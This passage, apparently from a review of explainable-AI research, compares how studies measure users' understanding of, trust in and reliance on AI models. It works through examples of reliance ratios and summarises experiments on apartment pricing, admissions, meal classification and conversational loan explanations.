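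Validation of this kind makes a questionnaire a better measure of people's perceptions, but not a test of what they know. The developers of the feature scale say that it records "self-reported perceptions rather than objective comprehension". Such a scale is the right tool for finding out whether users find an explanation confusing or feel they need more information.

A study that measures only perceived understanding can't show whether a rise in it is justified. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts that explained AI outputs, with and without a description written by a language model. The descriptions raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, with the largest gains among people who had the least experience of such charts. Truss and colleagues did not test participants' mental models objectively, so the descriptions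 may have taught beginners to read the charts, or may have given them the same false confidence that Chromik and colleagues observed. In Hase and Bansal's study, participants' ratings likewise did not predict how well they could anticipate a model's behaviour.

### Tests that could tell these cases apart

A second kind of test can often show why someone's predictions, stated rule and self-rating disagree. In the experiment with peaks and valleys, for example, one participant, Gita, might use the average height of the highlighted stretch. Another, Hugo, might have learned the real rule but be unable to describe it. A third, Ines, might be able to state the rule but apply it too slowly to finish in time.

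| Test | Gita | Hugo | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict ordinary cases quickly | usually right | right | often fails |
| State the rule | wrong | can't say | right |
| Predict cases where the two rules disagree | wrong | right | right, given time |
| Change a line to reverse the AI's answer | often fails | succeeds | succeeds, given time |

Researchers can distinguish Gita from Hugo by using unfamiliar cases where the two rules give different answers. For example, they could place a valley in a stretch where the line is already high. Gita would expect Class A because the average is high, but the AI would answer Class B. Ordinary cases would not reveal the difference, however many she saw.

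An intervention tests the same knowledge without asking people to put it into words. The researchers could give both people a line with a peak and ask them to change it so that the AI answers Class B. Hugo would turn the peak into a valley. Gita might lower the whole stretch but keep the peak's shape, so the AI would still answer Class A. Arora and colleagues' editing task with hotel reviews likewise revealed knowledge that their prediction test had missed.

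Asking for the rule is still useful, especially for finding people like Ines. Researchers could make the question fairer to Hugo by offering several rules to choose from, since recognising a rule is easier than describing it. The choices should include plausible wrong rules such as Gita's, and participants should see them only after the prediction test, because the list might teach them the answer. Baer and colleagues also suggest interviews, or asking people to think aloud while they predict.

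Researchers can find out whether someone like Ines lacks knowledge or only speed by giving her paper, more time, or a computer that carries out the steps she specifies. For a system that chooses at random, they can ask for the probability of each output. Someone who knows that borderline applications have a 70% chance of approval would then do better than someone who is certain the lender will approve them all.

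Studies that ask people to rate their own understanding could also ask them, before they see their results, how many of their predictions they expect to be right. Someone who expects six out of eight and gets three has overestimated by three, but researchers can't subtract a test score from a rating of 5 on a seven-point scale. A control group that rated its understanding twice, with an unrelated task in between, would show how much ratings fall without any test of understanding. A second set of predictions after the feedback would show whether people had become better at judging what they knew or had only lost confidence.

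## How do trust and reliance differ from each other and from understanding?

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on people who work with autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. They argue that when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely, trust guides whether they rely on it. Trust then partly replaces understanding, so a person's trust in a model is poor evidence that she understands it.

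### An attitude and a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. Earlier researchers had treated trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. To distinguish these, Lee and See use a framework by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

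For example, a loan officer might hear that the bank's model is right 80% of the time (a belief) and feel that she can depend on it (trust). She decides to use it today (an intention) and then accepts its recommendation (reliance). Her workload or her confidence in her own judgement could keep her from deciding to use the model even if she trusts it.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, describe the confusion that results when researchers use one word for both trust and reliance. Lai and Tan, who tested explanations on fake hotel reviews, reported that some explanations increased "trust", which they defined as the share of cases in which people followed the model. Cheng and colleagues (2019) explained a university admissions algorithm to people and then gave them a trust questionnaire. Revealing how the algorithm worked improved people's comprehension,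 but the explanations did not affect their trust. These results are compatible because Lai and Tan measured reliance, while Cheng and colleagues measured trust.

### Relying without trust, and trusting without relying

Ana may have followed the lending model without trusting it, because of the bank's instructions or a lack of time. People can also trust a system and not use it. Lee and See mention operators who intend to use an automated aid but don't have time to engage it, and others for whom engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1994 study in which operators did not use automation if they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. An expert might therefore trust a system a great deal and still work without it.

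In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026), 360 people judged whether mushrooms were edible or poisonous. They first practised on five mushrooms with an AI's explanations and feedback on each decision. For each of the next 20, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to the AI without seeing its answer. They gained 15 points for a correct decision and lost 10 or 25 for a wrong one, depending on their group.

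Participants delegated only 35% of the decisions to the AI, although nearly nine in ten said they knew little or nothing about identifying mushrooms. They misjudged 44.8% of the mushrooms they kept, while the AI misjudged about 20% of those they gave it. At those error rates, someone facing the larger penalty would gain an average of 7 points for each mushroom left to the AI and lose about 3 for each one they judged themselves. The size of the penalty did not significantly affect how often people delegated.

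By the end, most participants said they tended to trust the AI. Because they gave this rating after the last decision, some may have come to trust the AI too late to act on that trust. Another round of mushrooms would have shown whether they then delegated more.

### When trust is warranted

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) analyse what makes trust in a system well founded. They argue that people always trust an AI model to do something in particular, such as give correct recommendations or avoid discriminating by race, and they call this a contract. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of fulfilling it. A person trusts the model if she believes it has this capability, sees a risk that it will not fulfil the contract, and accepts that risk.

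Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing what the model can do would change how much the person trusts it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a model because of its polished interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, because a well-funded developer can often afford both. But this user would trust a worse model behind the same interface just as much, so the trust is unwarranted.

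Lee and See use a different standard, calibration, which is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. The person who trusted the model because of its interface may have well-calibrated trust if the model happens to be excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues suggest a test for warranted trust. Researchers measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. A larger change in trust indicates that more of the trust was warranted. The test works only if people can notice that the model has changed. Loans can take years to default, so a loan officer who trusted a model because of a careful audit might keep trusting it after it got worse, until somebody repeated the audit.

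Warranted trust can come from understanding how a model reasons, but it does not have to. Jacovi and colleagues call trust "intrinsic" if the person understands the model's actual reasoning and finds that it matches their own idea of good reasoning. They call it "extrinsic" if it comes from evidence about the model's behaviour, such as test results or an expert's assessment. A patient may trust a doctor intrinsically because the doctor cites respected studies, or extrinsically because the doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses. Understanding alone does not produce intrinsic trust. A layperson could follow every branch of a small decision tree for a specialist task and still not know whether a specialist would reason that way.

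Trust can also be limited to certain cases. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time, no better than chance, but is more accurate for some groups of people than for others. An explanation that revealed this pattern would let a user trust the model for the groups where it is more accurate, and she would also understand something about its errors. A single overall trust rating would not capture this limited trust, or the mixed attitude that Visser and colleagues describe, in which a person has high trust and high distrust at once and so uses a system while watching for its failures.

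### Two ratios for reliance

A simple count of appropriate reliance, like an agreement rate, includes cases in which people would have given the AI's answer anyway. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses two ratios that avoid this problem. Each person answers once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards.

**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** measures how often a person switches to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right.

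**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which the person kept their first answer, out of those where that answer was right and the advice was wrong.

Suppose a loan officer named Jonas decides 100 applications with a model's help. At first, he and the model are both right in 55 cases and both wrong in 5. Only the model is right in 25, and only Jonas is right in 15. He would therefore score 70% alone, and the model scores 80%. After seeing the advice, he switches in 15 of the 25 cases where only the model is right and holds firm in 6 of the 15 where only he is right:

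RAIR = 15/25 = 0.6

RSR = 6/15 = 0.4

If he never changes an answer that the model agrees with, he ends with 55 + 15 + 6 = 76 correct decisions.

Jonas has gained 6 percentage points, but he shows no ability to tell good advice from bad. When he and the model disagreed, he switched to its answer in 60% of the cases where it was right (15 of 25) and 60% of those where it was wrong (9 of 15). He could expect the same result from switching at random 60% of the time. His score rose only because the model was right in 25 of the 40 disagreements. He would have reached 80% by always following it.

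Jonas's ratios add up to 1, as they do for anyone who switches at the same rate whether the advice is right or wrong. A sum clearly above 1 is evidence that the person can tell right advice from wrong. Another officer, Kira, gives the same first answers, receives the same advice and also switches 24 times, but she chooses better when to switch.

| | Jonas | Kira |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's right answer, of 25 | 15 | 20 |
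| Kept own right answer, of 15 | 6 | 11 |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Switches, of 40 disagreements | 24 | 24 |
| Final decisions that match the model's, of 100 | 84 | 84 |
| Correct final decisions, of 100 | 76 | 86 |

A researcher who recorded only agreement or switching would see no difference between them. The simpler count of appropriate reliance would misleadingly make Jonas look somewhat selective, because his final decisions match 70 of the model's 80 right recommendations (88%) and 14 of its 20 wrong ones (70%). The whole difference between these rates comes from cases in which he had already given the same answer as the model.

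The two ratios leave out the 60 cases in which Jonas and the model agreed from the start. If the model's advice prompted Jonas to recheck and correct one of the 5 cases that both had got wrong, neither ratio would change. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 used RAIR and 9 used RSR, while 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions.

Studies should report both ratios because a change that raises one can lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw only feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanations. Both results would be expected if examples made people more willing to switch to the AI's advice, whether or not it was right.

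*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem with a combined score. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

### How closely trust and reliance go together

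Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, measured trust and reliance in the same people. They recruited 300 participants online and analysed the results of 298. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office, read the records of 15 students and judged whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI offered a prediction for every student and was right for 11 of the 15 (73%).

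About half of the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately. The others first gave their own answer and could then revise it. In each group, about half also saw an explanation that listed three relevant facts about the student. Nobody learned during the task whether their decisions were correct. At the end, participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the AI, and their average score was 3.22 out of 5.

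| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust and agreement with the AI | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Stated trust and switching to the AI's answer | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Agreement and switching | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.77 |

A correlation of 0.25 means that differences in stated trust account for only about 6% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. Spillner and colleagues note that researchers usually expect two measures of the same thing to correlate above 0.5 or 0.7. They conclude that trust and reliance are distinct but related.

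The true correlation may be stronger than 0.25, because 15 decisions give only a rough measure of a person's tendency to agree. If every participant had a 73% chance of agreeing in every case, luck alone would have given their agreement rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with the actual 12.5. Luck probably mattered less than this suggests, since some students were surely easier to judge than others, but it would still have weakened the measured correlation.

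Other results from the experiment also suggest that trust and reliance are distinct, because different factors affected them. Participants who said they knew more about the subject trusted the AI more but did not rely on it more. Explanations were associated with higher trust among people who answered first (3.34, compared with 3.20 without explanations) and lower trust among those who saw the prediction immediately (3.09, compared with 3.25), but had no significant effect on reliance. Answering first made people more likely to accept wrong advice but had no overall effect on trust. This is a problem for RAIR and RSR, because researchers can calculate them only if people answer first, which may change how much they rely on the AI.

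The participants had nothing to lose if they followed bad advice, because their decisions did not affect the students' futures. It is therefore doubtful whether the questionnaire measured trust as Jacovi and colleagues define it. People with something at stake might show a closer or looser match between what they say and what they do.

Sun found a somewhat stronger relationship in the fact-checking user study. Participants' answers to questions about relying on the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, and at 0.26 with how often they used its explanations. In Lee and See's terms, such questions may come closer to measuring an intention than an attitude, and intentions are one step nearer to behaviour. This could explain the higher figure, but so could the difference in tasks.

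An earlier experiment suggested that trust and reliance might even move in opposite directions. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. Participants answered, then saw the predictions of a supposed AI that was right exactly half the time, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also saw "bogus explanations", which sounded plausible but had no connection with how the predictions were made. The researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and had ChatGPT write each explanation around it.

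| | No explanations | Bogus explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 40 |
| Switched to the AI's answer at least once | 10 | 7 |
| Average share of disagreements in which people switched | 8% | 8% |
| Answered the trust questionnaire | 16 | 15 |
| Median trust, from −2 to 2 | −0.55 | −0.22 |

People who saw bogus explanations reported more trust, or at least less distrust, but three fewer of them ever switched from their own first answer to the AI's than in the other group. The difference in who switched could easily be chance, and the average rate of switching was the same in both groups. Only 31 of the 80 participants answered the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also spent longer on the songs and scored higher before seeing any predictions (70% compared with 63%), so its members may have had less reason to switch. The experiment therefore raises the possibility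 that trust and reliance conflict but does not establish it.

The participants' comments are still worrying. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, although participants had been told that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics. No one pointed this out, and most who commented on the explanations found them plausible. If the explanations did raise trust, the increase was unwarranted, because the explanations would have sounded just as convincing with a better or a worse AI.

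### What trust and reliance reveal about understanding

A person may trust a model because she understands it, but Lee and See list other reasons. She may know that it has performed well in the past, or believe that its designers built it for the purpose she has in mind. Her trust rating does not show which of these reasons she has.

In *User trust and understanding of explainable AI*, Branley-Bell, Whitworth and Coventry (2020) asked 70 participants about trust and understanding separately. Participants saw biopsy results for three patients being tested for breast cancer. Each patient was diagnosed by a different model: a decision tree, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted features) or a neural network. A diagram showed how each model worked. For each diagnosis, participants rated how much they trusted it to be accurate and how well they understood how the system had reached it.

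Trust differed significantly between the three diagrams, but ratings of understanding did not. Branley-Bell and colleagues conclude that understanding is not the only factor in trust, and that their results "question the contribution of understanding towards user trust". Ratings of trust, and to a lesser degree of understanding, were also biased towards malignant diagnoses.

Participants did not have to predict a diagnosis or explain how a model worked, so the experiment provides evidence only about perceived understanding, not actual understanding. The comparison between diagrams also doesn't show whether individuals who felt they understood a diagram better also trusted it more. The experiment does show that a difference in trust between two explanations need not reflect a difference in how well people think they understand them.

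Reliance is no better a measure of what people know about a model. Even Kira's high ratios do not show that she knows anything about how the bank's model behaves. She may just know when her own first answer was a guess, and switch in those cases. She would then do just as well with an unfamiliar model that gave the same advice, and might fail a test of predicting either model's recommendations.

Dana is the opposite case. She knew the lending model's cut-off, so she could predict every recommendation, but she wrongly thought that people repaid only above that same income. Her own answers always matched the model's, so she would never disagree with it and nobody could calculate either ratio for her. Her agreement rate would be 100%, the same as Ana's, although Ana followed every recommendation without being able to predict any of them better than chance.

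## What happens when one experiment measures several of these outcomes?

To tell Dana from Ana, a researcher has to test understanding and record reliance in the same experiment.

### A transparent model of apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured several of these outcomes in four experiments. The 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood, most with help from a linear regression, a model that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of each feature. In the first experiment, the researchers divided 1,250 people into five groups. One group had no model, and the other four each saw a different version of it. The versions used either two features or eight, and were either "clear", showing the amounts, or a "black box", showing only the final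 price.

All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. With one exception, the two-feature and eight-feature models also gave the same rounded price, so differences between these four groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

Participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of 12 new apartments, they guessed the model's price, saw its actual output and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. These answers provided three measures:

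- **Understanding** was the gap between the person's guess and the model's output, so a smaller gap was better.
- **Reliance** was the gap between the person's final estimate and the model's output on ten ordinary apartments. People with a small gap were following the model closely, which was usually wise because it was more accurate than they were.
- **Detection of mistakes** was the same gap on two unusual apartments that the model overpriced. Here a larger gap was better.

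The researchers invented one of the unusual apartments, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the apartment's predicted price by $700,000.

People who saw a clear two-feature model predicted its outputs significantly better than the other groups did, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. When the model overpriced a three-bathroom apartment, people with a clear model stayed closer to its price than people with a black box, so they were worse at correcting a large mistake.

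Participants also rated their confidence that the model was right. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence 0.25 points higher for the clear two-feature model than for the eight-feature black box, although they followed both models equally closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

Displaying the formula did not always help people predict the model. Those who saw the clear eight-feature version made worse predictions than the other groups, even though they had everything they needed to calculate the answer. Adding up eight amounts for every apartment was probably too much work. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the data, but the result appeared in both of the first two experiments.

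The formula also stayed on the screen during the prediction test, so people with the clear two-feature model may have done well by doing the arithmetic rather than by using anything they had learned. A pilot for the third experiment suggests that people with this model did learn something, because the prices they estimated for a new apartment before seeing the model's output were closer to that output than other participants' estimates were.

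Having a model made people more accurate on ordinary apartments, but they would have done better still by copying its prices. In the first experiment, accuracy did not differ meaningfully between the four versions.

### Why people missed the mistakes

The second experiment had 750 new participants and used prices one-tenth as high, to match typical American homes. The results were nearly the same, so unfamiliarity with New York prices does not explain them.

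In the third experiment, people estimated the price of all 12 apartments before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its outputs. The researchers used the two estimates to calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the model's price as a share of the gap between that price and their first estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a model price of $1,000,000 and ends at $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. There was again no significant difference between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. This time, people with clear models corrected the mistakes about as well as everyone else.

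Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons for the change. One was anchoring, because people in the first two experiments could still see their guess of the model's price when they gave their final estimate. Those who knew the formula had guessed a high price for the three-bathroom apartment. Those with a black box had wrongly expected the model to allow for the odd layout, so they had guessed a lower price, closer to the truth. Like Fay, the loan officer who misjudged the model's cut-off, they could still notice when its output was wrong.

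The other possible reason was that the numbers in a clear model distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested this by removing the guessing step and warning half of the participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people with a clear model still corrected the model's mistakes less than people with a black-box model did, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. With the warning, people corrected the mistakes more, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant.

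These results are consistent with distraction but don't establish it, because the warning told people where to look and might have helped even if distraction wasn't the problem. This experiment used only the two-feature model, which displayed few numbers. A visible formula may also make a wrong price look justified. Before the first experiment, the researchers noted that people might follow a model more if they understood how it reached its price.

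### Better understanding without more trust

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured understanding and trust but not reliance, because participants made no decisions of their own. The researchers asked 199 people to learn how an algorithm sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. A control group saw only a list of the 15 attributes that the algorithm used. The other four groups each had a different interface, which was either static or interactive and either "white-box" or "black-box". Static interfaces showed a fixed set of applicants, while interactive ones let people change an applicant's details and see the resulting decision. White-box interfaces also had a bar chart, absent from the black-box ones, of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision.

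Participants then took a 12-question quiz. Some questions asked for the algorithm's decision on an applicant, and others asked which change would most improve an applicant's chances. Three questions were about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden. Participants could guess that better grades would help, but they had to have studied the algorithm to know the effect of "Unnamed Attribute 1". They also rated their understanding and their trust on seven-point scales.

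The table shows each group's average, calculated from the regression results. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the control group.

| Interface | Quiz score, of 12 | Rated understanding, 1 to 7 | Trust, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes (control) | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.46 |
| Black-box static | 5.18 | 4.98 | 4.48 |
| White-box static | 5.97* | 5.00 | 4.70 |
| Black-box interactive | 6.94* | 5.34* | 4.70 |
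| White-box interactive | 7.50* | 5.39* | 4.51 |

Cheng and colleagues write that all four interfaces raised quiz scores, but the increase from the static black-box version was not significant. The interactive versions raised scores most, though people who could change the applicants' details spent five to seven minutes longer than the control group. Trust did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

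The bar chart raised people's scores by 0.6 to 0.8 of a correct answer but barely raised their ratings of their own understanding. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart showed people how complicated the algorithm was, which made them less sure of what they had learned. This result is the reverse of the illusion of explanatory depth, because people understood more without feeling that they did.

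Participants who reported more technical literacy rated their understanding and trust higher but did no better on the quiz. Those with a bachelor's degree answered about one more quiz question correctly but did not rate their understanding higher.

Participants' comments suggest why trust stayed the same. Some disliked having a machine decide who gets into university, and learning how it worked did not address that objection. Others distrusted the algorithm because the attributes' names were hidden. The researchers had hidden the names only for the quiz, so the test of understanding may have lowered trust in every group.

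*Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports a similar result for a system that forecasts numbers. It tested explanations that pointed to unusual values in the data behind a bad forecast. The explanations helped people understand large errors but did not affect their trust or their support for using the system.

Understanding and trust can also rise together. In both experiments in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022), people learned what would have made a model more or less confident, and their understanding and trust increased. People may get a reason to depend on a model from an explanation of its confidence, but not from a breakdown of an admissions formula.

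### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

A prediction test makes people pay attention to the AI. People making a decision can ignore its explanation, so their performance on one task may be a poor guide to their performance on the other. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, using 24 photographs of meals. The question about each meal was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of its nutrients.

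A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. Participants saw a different kind of explanation in each half of the experiment. One kind showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In the other, 102 people answered the question about fat themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no help.

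| | Example photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Average trust, 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
| **Deciding with the AI's help** | | |
| Average trust, 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
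| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted it more when it showed examples, while people who made decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients. A developer who chose between the two designs using trust ratings from a prediction test would have picked the one that people making decisions trusted less.

Among the decision-makers, trust was also a misleading measure of which explanation helped people catch errors. They trusted the AI more when it gave ingredient lists but corrected its mistakes more often when it gave examples. Overall accuracy was similar with both, because the AI was usually right. Based on the figures in the table, people would be about 1.5 percentage points more accurate with examples. If the AI were wrong half the time, the same behaviour would give a difference of 6 points.

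Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the results. People in the prediction experiment rated the ingredient lists as more demanding than the examples. When making decisions, people may have avoided that effort by accepting the AI's recommendation. The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while they made decisions, which forces them to engage with the explanations. Eight preferred the examples, as most people in the prediction experiment had. This is suggestive, but the group was small and mostly graduate students.

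The prediction test was weak. Participants could see how much fat each meal really contained, so they could have matched the AI 75% of the time by giving the true answer for every meal, but they matched it only 64% of the time. The equal scores for the two explanations therefore don't show that they were equally good at teaching people how the AI behaved. Besides the task, the two experiments also differed in their explanations, which included the AI's recommendation for decision-makers but not for participants in the prediction test.

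Explanations of either kind seemed to help decision-makers. People who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw recommendations alone and 46% for people with no help. They also reported more trust (3.56 compared with 3.17) and better understanding (3.84 compared with 3.67). But the evidence for the 6-point gain in accuracy is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the test treated 2,016 answers from only 84 people as independent, and 19 of those people saw no explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the reversal in trust is less likely to be due to chance.

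### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The effect of an explanation may also depend on what people already know about the task. Wang and Yin (2021) tested this in *Are Explanations Helpful?* by running the same comparison on two tasks. In one, 782 people judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people judged whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the reoffending task.

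Each participant worked through 32 cases, making a prediction, seeing the model's prediction and then making a final decision. A control group saw no explanations. The other groups saw one of four kinds:

- **Feature importance** shows how much each feature matters to the model.
- **Feature contribution** shows how each feature affected the prediction for this case.
- **Nearest neighbours** are similar past cases.
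- **Counterfactuals** describe changes that would lead to a different prediction.

Wang and Yin judged the explanations by whether they improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognise when it was uncertain, and supported "calibrated trust". They tested understanding with factual questions and self-ratings after the last case. To see whether people recognised uncertainty, they included some cases in which the model was confident and others in which it was not. They classed trust as appropriate, too high or too low. Because people decided both before and after seeing the model's prediction, this measure of trust is closer to what other researchers call appropriate reliance than to an attitude questionnaire.

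*Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021) reports that many of the explanations met none of the three standards on the unfamiliar task. On the familiar task, feature contribution met more of the standards than the other kinds of explanation did. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust even on the familiar task, although researchers consider them close to the way people explain decisions to one another. A longer version of the paper, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, added a third experiment and found that feature contribution kept its advantage on familiar tasks when the model was more complex.

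These results fit the argument by Chen and colleagues that explanations help by letting people apply their intuitions. A person who sees that a model raised a defendant's predicted risk because of earlier arrests can consider whether that makes sense, but few people can do the same for a prediction based on a forest's soil and altitude. But the two tasks also differ in other ways, including how much people care about the answer. Teaching some participants about forests before the task would better test whether familiarity made the difference.

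### Conversations about loans

Language models let people question an AI about its recommendations in ordinary language. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether such conversations help. The 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

A control group saw only the AI's recommendations. The other groups could also explore five kinds of explanation, such as which features mattered most and the smallest change that would reverse the recommendation. They did this through a dashboard, one of two scripted chatbots, or an agent powered by the language model GPT-4 that answered typed questions. One of the chatbots also compared the AI's reasons with those participants had given for their own first decision.

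| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Scripted chat with comparison | GPT-4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 61 | 61 | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| Minutes spent on the study | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
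| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |

All four interfaces made people follow the AI more, but none significantly improved their decisions. Anyone who copied every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time, more often than the average participant in any group. People who saw explanations were much less likely to keep a right answer when the AI gave wrong advice. This drop was largest with the GPT-4 agent, whose users did significantly worse than users of the dashboard.

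The first scripted chatbot made people better at accepting correct advice. Their relative AI reliance was 0.60, compared with 0.35 in the control group, though the overall comparison between groups did not meet the stricter of the paper's two significance thresholds (p = 0.026).

The evidence on understanding is weaker. According to the abstract, the conversational interface could bring about a better understanding than the dashboard, but the results don't support this hypothesis. People rated their understanding about equally whether they used the dashboard or the scripted chatbots. He and colleagues did not compare understanding in these groups with the control group, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations improved it.

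Their objective measure is also flawed, because it shows how far people shared the AI's reasons rather than whether they knew what those reasons were. Participants named the three features that had most influenced their own decision, and the researchers checked how well these matched the features SHAP ranked highest for the AI. Users of the GPT-4 agent did significantly worse on this measure than users of the other interfaces. But someone who knew exactly which features the AI used, and disagreed with it, would also score badly.

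The researchers measured trust with three scales from an established questionnaire. The dashboard and scripted chatbots raised scores on only one, which measures how understandable and predictable people find the system. That is closer to perceived understanding than to willingness to depend on the system. Ratings of the AI's reliability and of trust itself did not change significantly.

He and colleagues think that the interfaces gave people an illusion of explanatory depth. Their evidence is that people who rated their understanding and trust higher also tended to over-rely on the AI. This is plausible, but unlike Chromik and colleagues, they did not test for the illusion directly. Long, fluent answers may have persuaded people instead. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plans, and newer language models might have a different effect.

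### The results side by side

The table lists the main comparisons. "No change" means the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and a dash means they either did not measure the outcome or did not report that comparison.

| Comparison | Understanding | Trust | Reliance | Appropriate reliance | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues: clear two-feature model instead of a black box | Demonstrated: rose | Confidence in the model rose in one experiment, no change in another | No change | Large mistakes corrected less in three of four experiments | No change |
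| Cheng and colleagues: interactive interface instead of a list of attributes | Demonstrated: rose. Perceived: rose | No change | – | – | – |
| Buçinca and colleagues: explanations instead of none | Perceived: rose | Rose | – | – | Rose |
| Buçinca and colleagues: examples instead of ingredient lists | Demonstrated: no change. Perceived: no change | Fell among decision-makers | – | Wrong advice rejected more | No change |
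| Wang and Yin: explanations on a familiar task | Varied by explanation | – | – | Varied by explanation | – |
| Wang and Yin: explanations on an unfamiliar task | No improvement from many explanations | – | – | No improvement from many explanations | – |
| He and colleagues: dashboard or scripted chat instead of no explanation | Perceived: rose on one scale | No change | Rose | Wrong advice rejected less | No change |
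| He and colleagues: GPT-4 agent instead of a dashboard | Match with the AI's reasons: fell | No change | No change | Wrong advice rejected less | No change |

The best-supported difference between these outcomes is that people can understand a system better without trusting it more. Cheng and colleagues found this for an admissions algorithm, and it also appeared with explanations of bad forecasts. It does not always hold, because explanations of a model's confidence raised both understanding and trust.

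In three rows of the table, from two studies published seven years apart, explanations made people less likely to reject wrong advice. The apartment and loan experiments may show different effects, however. In the apartment experiments, people with a clear model followed it no more than usual on ordinary cases and went wrong only on strange ones. People given explanations in the loan experiment followed the AI more in general, accepting more of both its good and bad advice.

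Reliance can also rise without improving decisions much, as it did in the loan experiment. The loan AI was right 70% of the time, only 8 percentage points more than participants who saw its recommendations without explanations. People therefore had much less to gain from following it than participants did in Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, where the model was far more accurate than its users.

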